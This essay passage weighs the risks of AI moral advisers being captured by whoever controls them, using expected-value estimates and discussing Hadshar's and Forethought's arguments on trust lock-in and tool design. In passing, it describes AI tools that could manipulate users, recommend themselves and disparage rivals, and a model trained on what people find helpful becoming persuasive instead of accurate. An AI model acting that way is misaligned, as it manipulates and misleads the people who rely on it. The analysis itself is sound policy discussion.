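Hardly anyone can know who will control the main moral advisers in 20 years. If an ally and a rival are equally likely to control them, the expected value on these figures is −10 for capture and +10 for free reflection. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should then want nobody to control them.

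An actor that expects to win may not be persuaded. If q is the chance that its own side will hold control, it should prefer capture to free reflection when

20 × q − 40 × (1 − q) > 10

which means that q must be above 83%. Few actors could honestly claim such good odds. But the result depends on how much the actor values winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. Someone who accepts this, and is certain of her own values, might put the gain from an ally's capture at 200 instead of 20. She should then prefer capture even if her side had only a 21% chance of winning.

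But such an actor may be overconfident about winning. If three rivals each think they have a 60% chance of winning, at least two of them are wrong. It may also lose control later. If it has a 90% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its successors share its values, the chance of both is 72%, below the 83% it needed when winning was worth 20. Its certainty may also be misplaced, in which case capture would protect its mistakes from correction.

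An actor that could capture everyone else's moral reasoning may do better by bargaining with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider some form of trade or compromise between groups with different values the most likely route to a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions. An actor that attempts capture will have trouble getting others to trust it in a bargain.

None of these replies works if the actor thinks someone is bound to take control. It then has to choose between its own control and a rival's, and even a small chance of winning is better than none. So two groups that would both prefer free reflection could end up fighting over the tool. To avoid that, each needs to be able to check that the other isn't taking control, so outside audits matter to rivals as well as to users.

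Actors often pursue power without good odds of winning it. Hadshar notes that the United States seeks dominance in AI and that companies race to develop artificial general intelligence first, though none can know it will win. She also worries that the leaders could buy off potential opponents, because advanced AI may make anyone who owns capital very rich. The argument from ignorance is therefore most useful to those who are unlikely to win, such as smaller countries, churches and ordinary voters. They have the best chance of agreeing on limits before anyone has a clear lead.

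### The case for building trusted tools now

Hadshar's *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) argues that tools for clear thinking are among the best protections against a small group taking power. She wrote it in half an hour and deliberately made only the case in favour. She first points out that control of information has historically helped leaders weaken democracies and plotters carry out coups. One study she cites found that freedom of expression and of civil society usually erode first when a democracy declines, though other scholars think courts and other checks do.

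Hadshar argues that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority. Courts and legislators would also find it easier to resist, because they respond to public opinion. An executive might still be strong enough to ignore the public, or might collude with powerful companies, but people who saw this coming could organise against it earlier.

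The tools could help without everyone using them. Journalists could use AI to investigate public sources, and lawyers, economists and academics could use it to trace where claims come from. A tool that prompted reflection could matter a great deal even if only a few key decision-makers used it. Supporters can also build these tools without waiting for new laws. Hadshar adds that the tools would not depend on government or company policy, so they might still protect people if both failed.

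This last claim is doubtful for tools that run on a large company's base model, because a company that had gone wrong could alter them. Narrow adoption also has a drawback, since steering an AI adviser used by a dozen ministers might be as useful to a controller as steering millions of voters, and far fewer people would be able to notice.

Hadshar's argument is also stronger for facts than for values. Most of her examples help people find out who is doing what, and users can often check the results. A citizen who learns that a minister has secretly weakened the courts may not need a moral adviser to tell her that this is wrong. But understanding one's own interests doesn't settle disputes about what people owe to animals or to future generations.

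### The case for waiting

Those who would rather wait argue that a trusted tool gives power to whoever ends up controlling it. Forethought points out that if people come to deal with the world mainly through AI systems, influencing many of those systems at once could be much easier than influencing many people or organisations. Honest builders may create this power for someone else. If a charity builds a fair moral adviser that 20 million people come to trust, then runs out of money and sells it, the buyer gets the users' trust along with the software.

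Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls a related danger trust lock-in. Someone with an agenda could present a tool as neutral and use it to manipulate people, or a mediocre tool could become popular before a better one existed. Either tool might then keep recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. The essay predicts that AI will do a growing share of the work of building such tools. Tools that track misinformation currently need editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible builders tend to have more of. If AI can supply these, computing power, which irresponsible builders can also buy, will matter more.

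Well-meaning developers could also mislead people by accident, because they have no good test of whether a philosophical distinction clarifies an issue or merely satisfies the reader. If they train a model on what people find helpful, the model may become persuasive instead of accurate. A controller could exploit the same weakness deliberately.

Forethought replies that some tool will gain the advantage of being first whether or not careful people build one. If everyone who worries about trust lock-in stays out, builders who don't worry about it will set the standard. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that waiting will keep the market empty, but it is weaker if a respectable new adviser would mainly attract people who now discuss moral questions with friends.

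The two sides therefore disagree partly about how many people will rely on AI even without better tools. If 90% of the population would rely on the existing tools, with their 30% risk of capture, the expected value without better tools would be −4.5 instead of −2.5. Tools that cut the risk only to 28% would then be an improvement, at −3.6. On these figures, such tools do good if more than 72% of people would otherwise have relied on the existing ones, and harm if fewer would have. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar predicted that the world will change so fast that people will have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention. If she is right, waiting achieves little. But people might rely on AI to filter the news without relying on it for moral verdicts.

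### Building tools that are less useful to controllers

As a compromise, Forethought suggests that organisations with good intentions but little money could test other people's tools instead of building their own, because those with the best incentives often can't afford to develop the best systems. Testing can reduce the risk of capture without attracting many new users, though a good rating will attract some. Forethought's earlier essay on AI and epistemics adds that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need to get powerful tools at about the same time so they can check one another. Forethought would also ban paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer.

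Builders can settle who controls a tool before they promote it. The charity could require in its charter that any buyer publish every change to the adviser and tell users about the sale beforehand. A government could still override the charter by law, but users would at least know their adviser had a new owner.

Another approach is to build tools that train users' own reasoning. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes "reflection scaffolding", an AI coach that helps people through difficult situations by asking questions, and learning systems that adapt to what each person needs. Suppose such a tool delivered 60% of the benefit of an adviser that gives verdicts, but only 30% of the harm if someone captured it, because its users could reason better without it. G would then be 6 and L would be 12, and the acceptable risk would rise from 20% to 33%. With a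 25% risk and 90% of people using it, the expected value would be

0.9 × (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 12) = 1.35

compared with −2.25 for the adviser that gives verdicts.

Nobody has measured these percentages for moral reasoning. The Turkish mathematics students who got hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss of skill that other students suffered, which is mildly encouraging. But whoever controls the coach could choose its questions, as with Koralus's philosophy tutor, and users may trust a coach more if it seems to have made them wiser than if it just gives answers.

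The same series of design sketches includes "guardian angels", which run in the background and warn people when they are about to do something they might regret. These seem riskier than a coach because the controller would decide what counts as regrettable, and the warning would arrive just before the user acted.

A tool could also set out facts and arguments without giving a moral verdict. This would rule out the most direct form of steering, but a controller could still choose which arguments to include. Many users want an answer, and most of the chatbots that NPR's reporter pressed to recommend candidates soon did. If one company's adviser kept declining to give verdicts, some of its users would move to a competitor that gave them.

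As a compromise, the tool could ask each user to write down her own answer and a reason for it before giving its view. Ruth could then see whether the conversation had changed her mind about assisted dying, and which argument had persuaded her. Users in a hurry might type anything to get past that step, so designers would need to test whether it helps.
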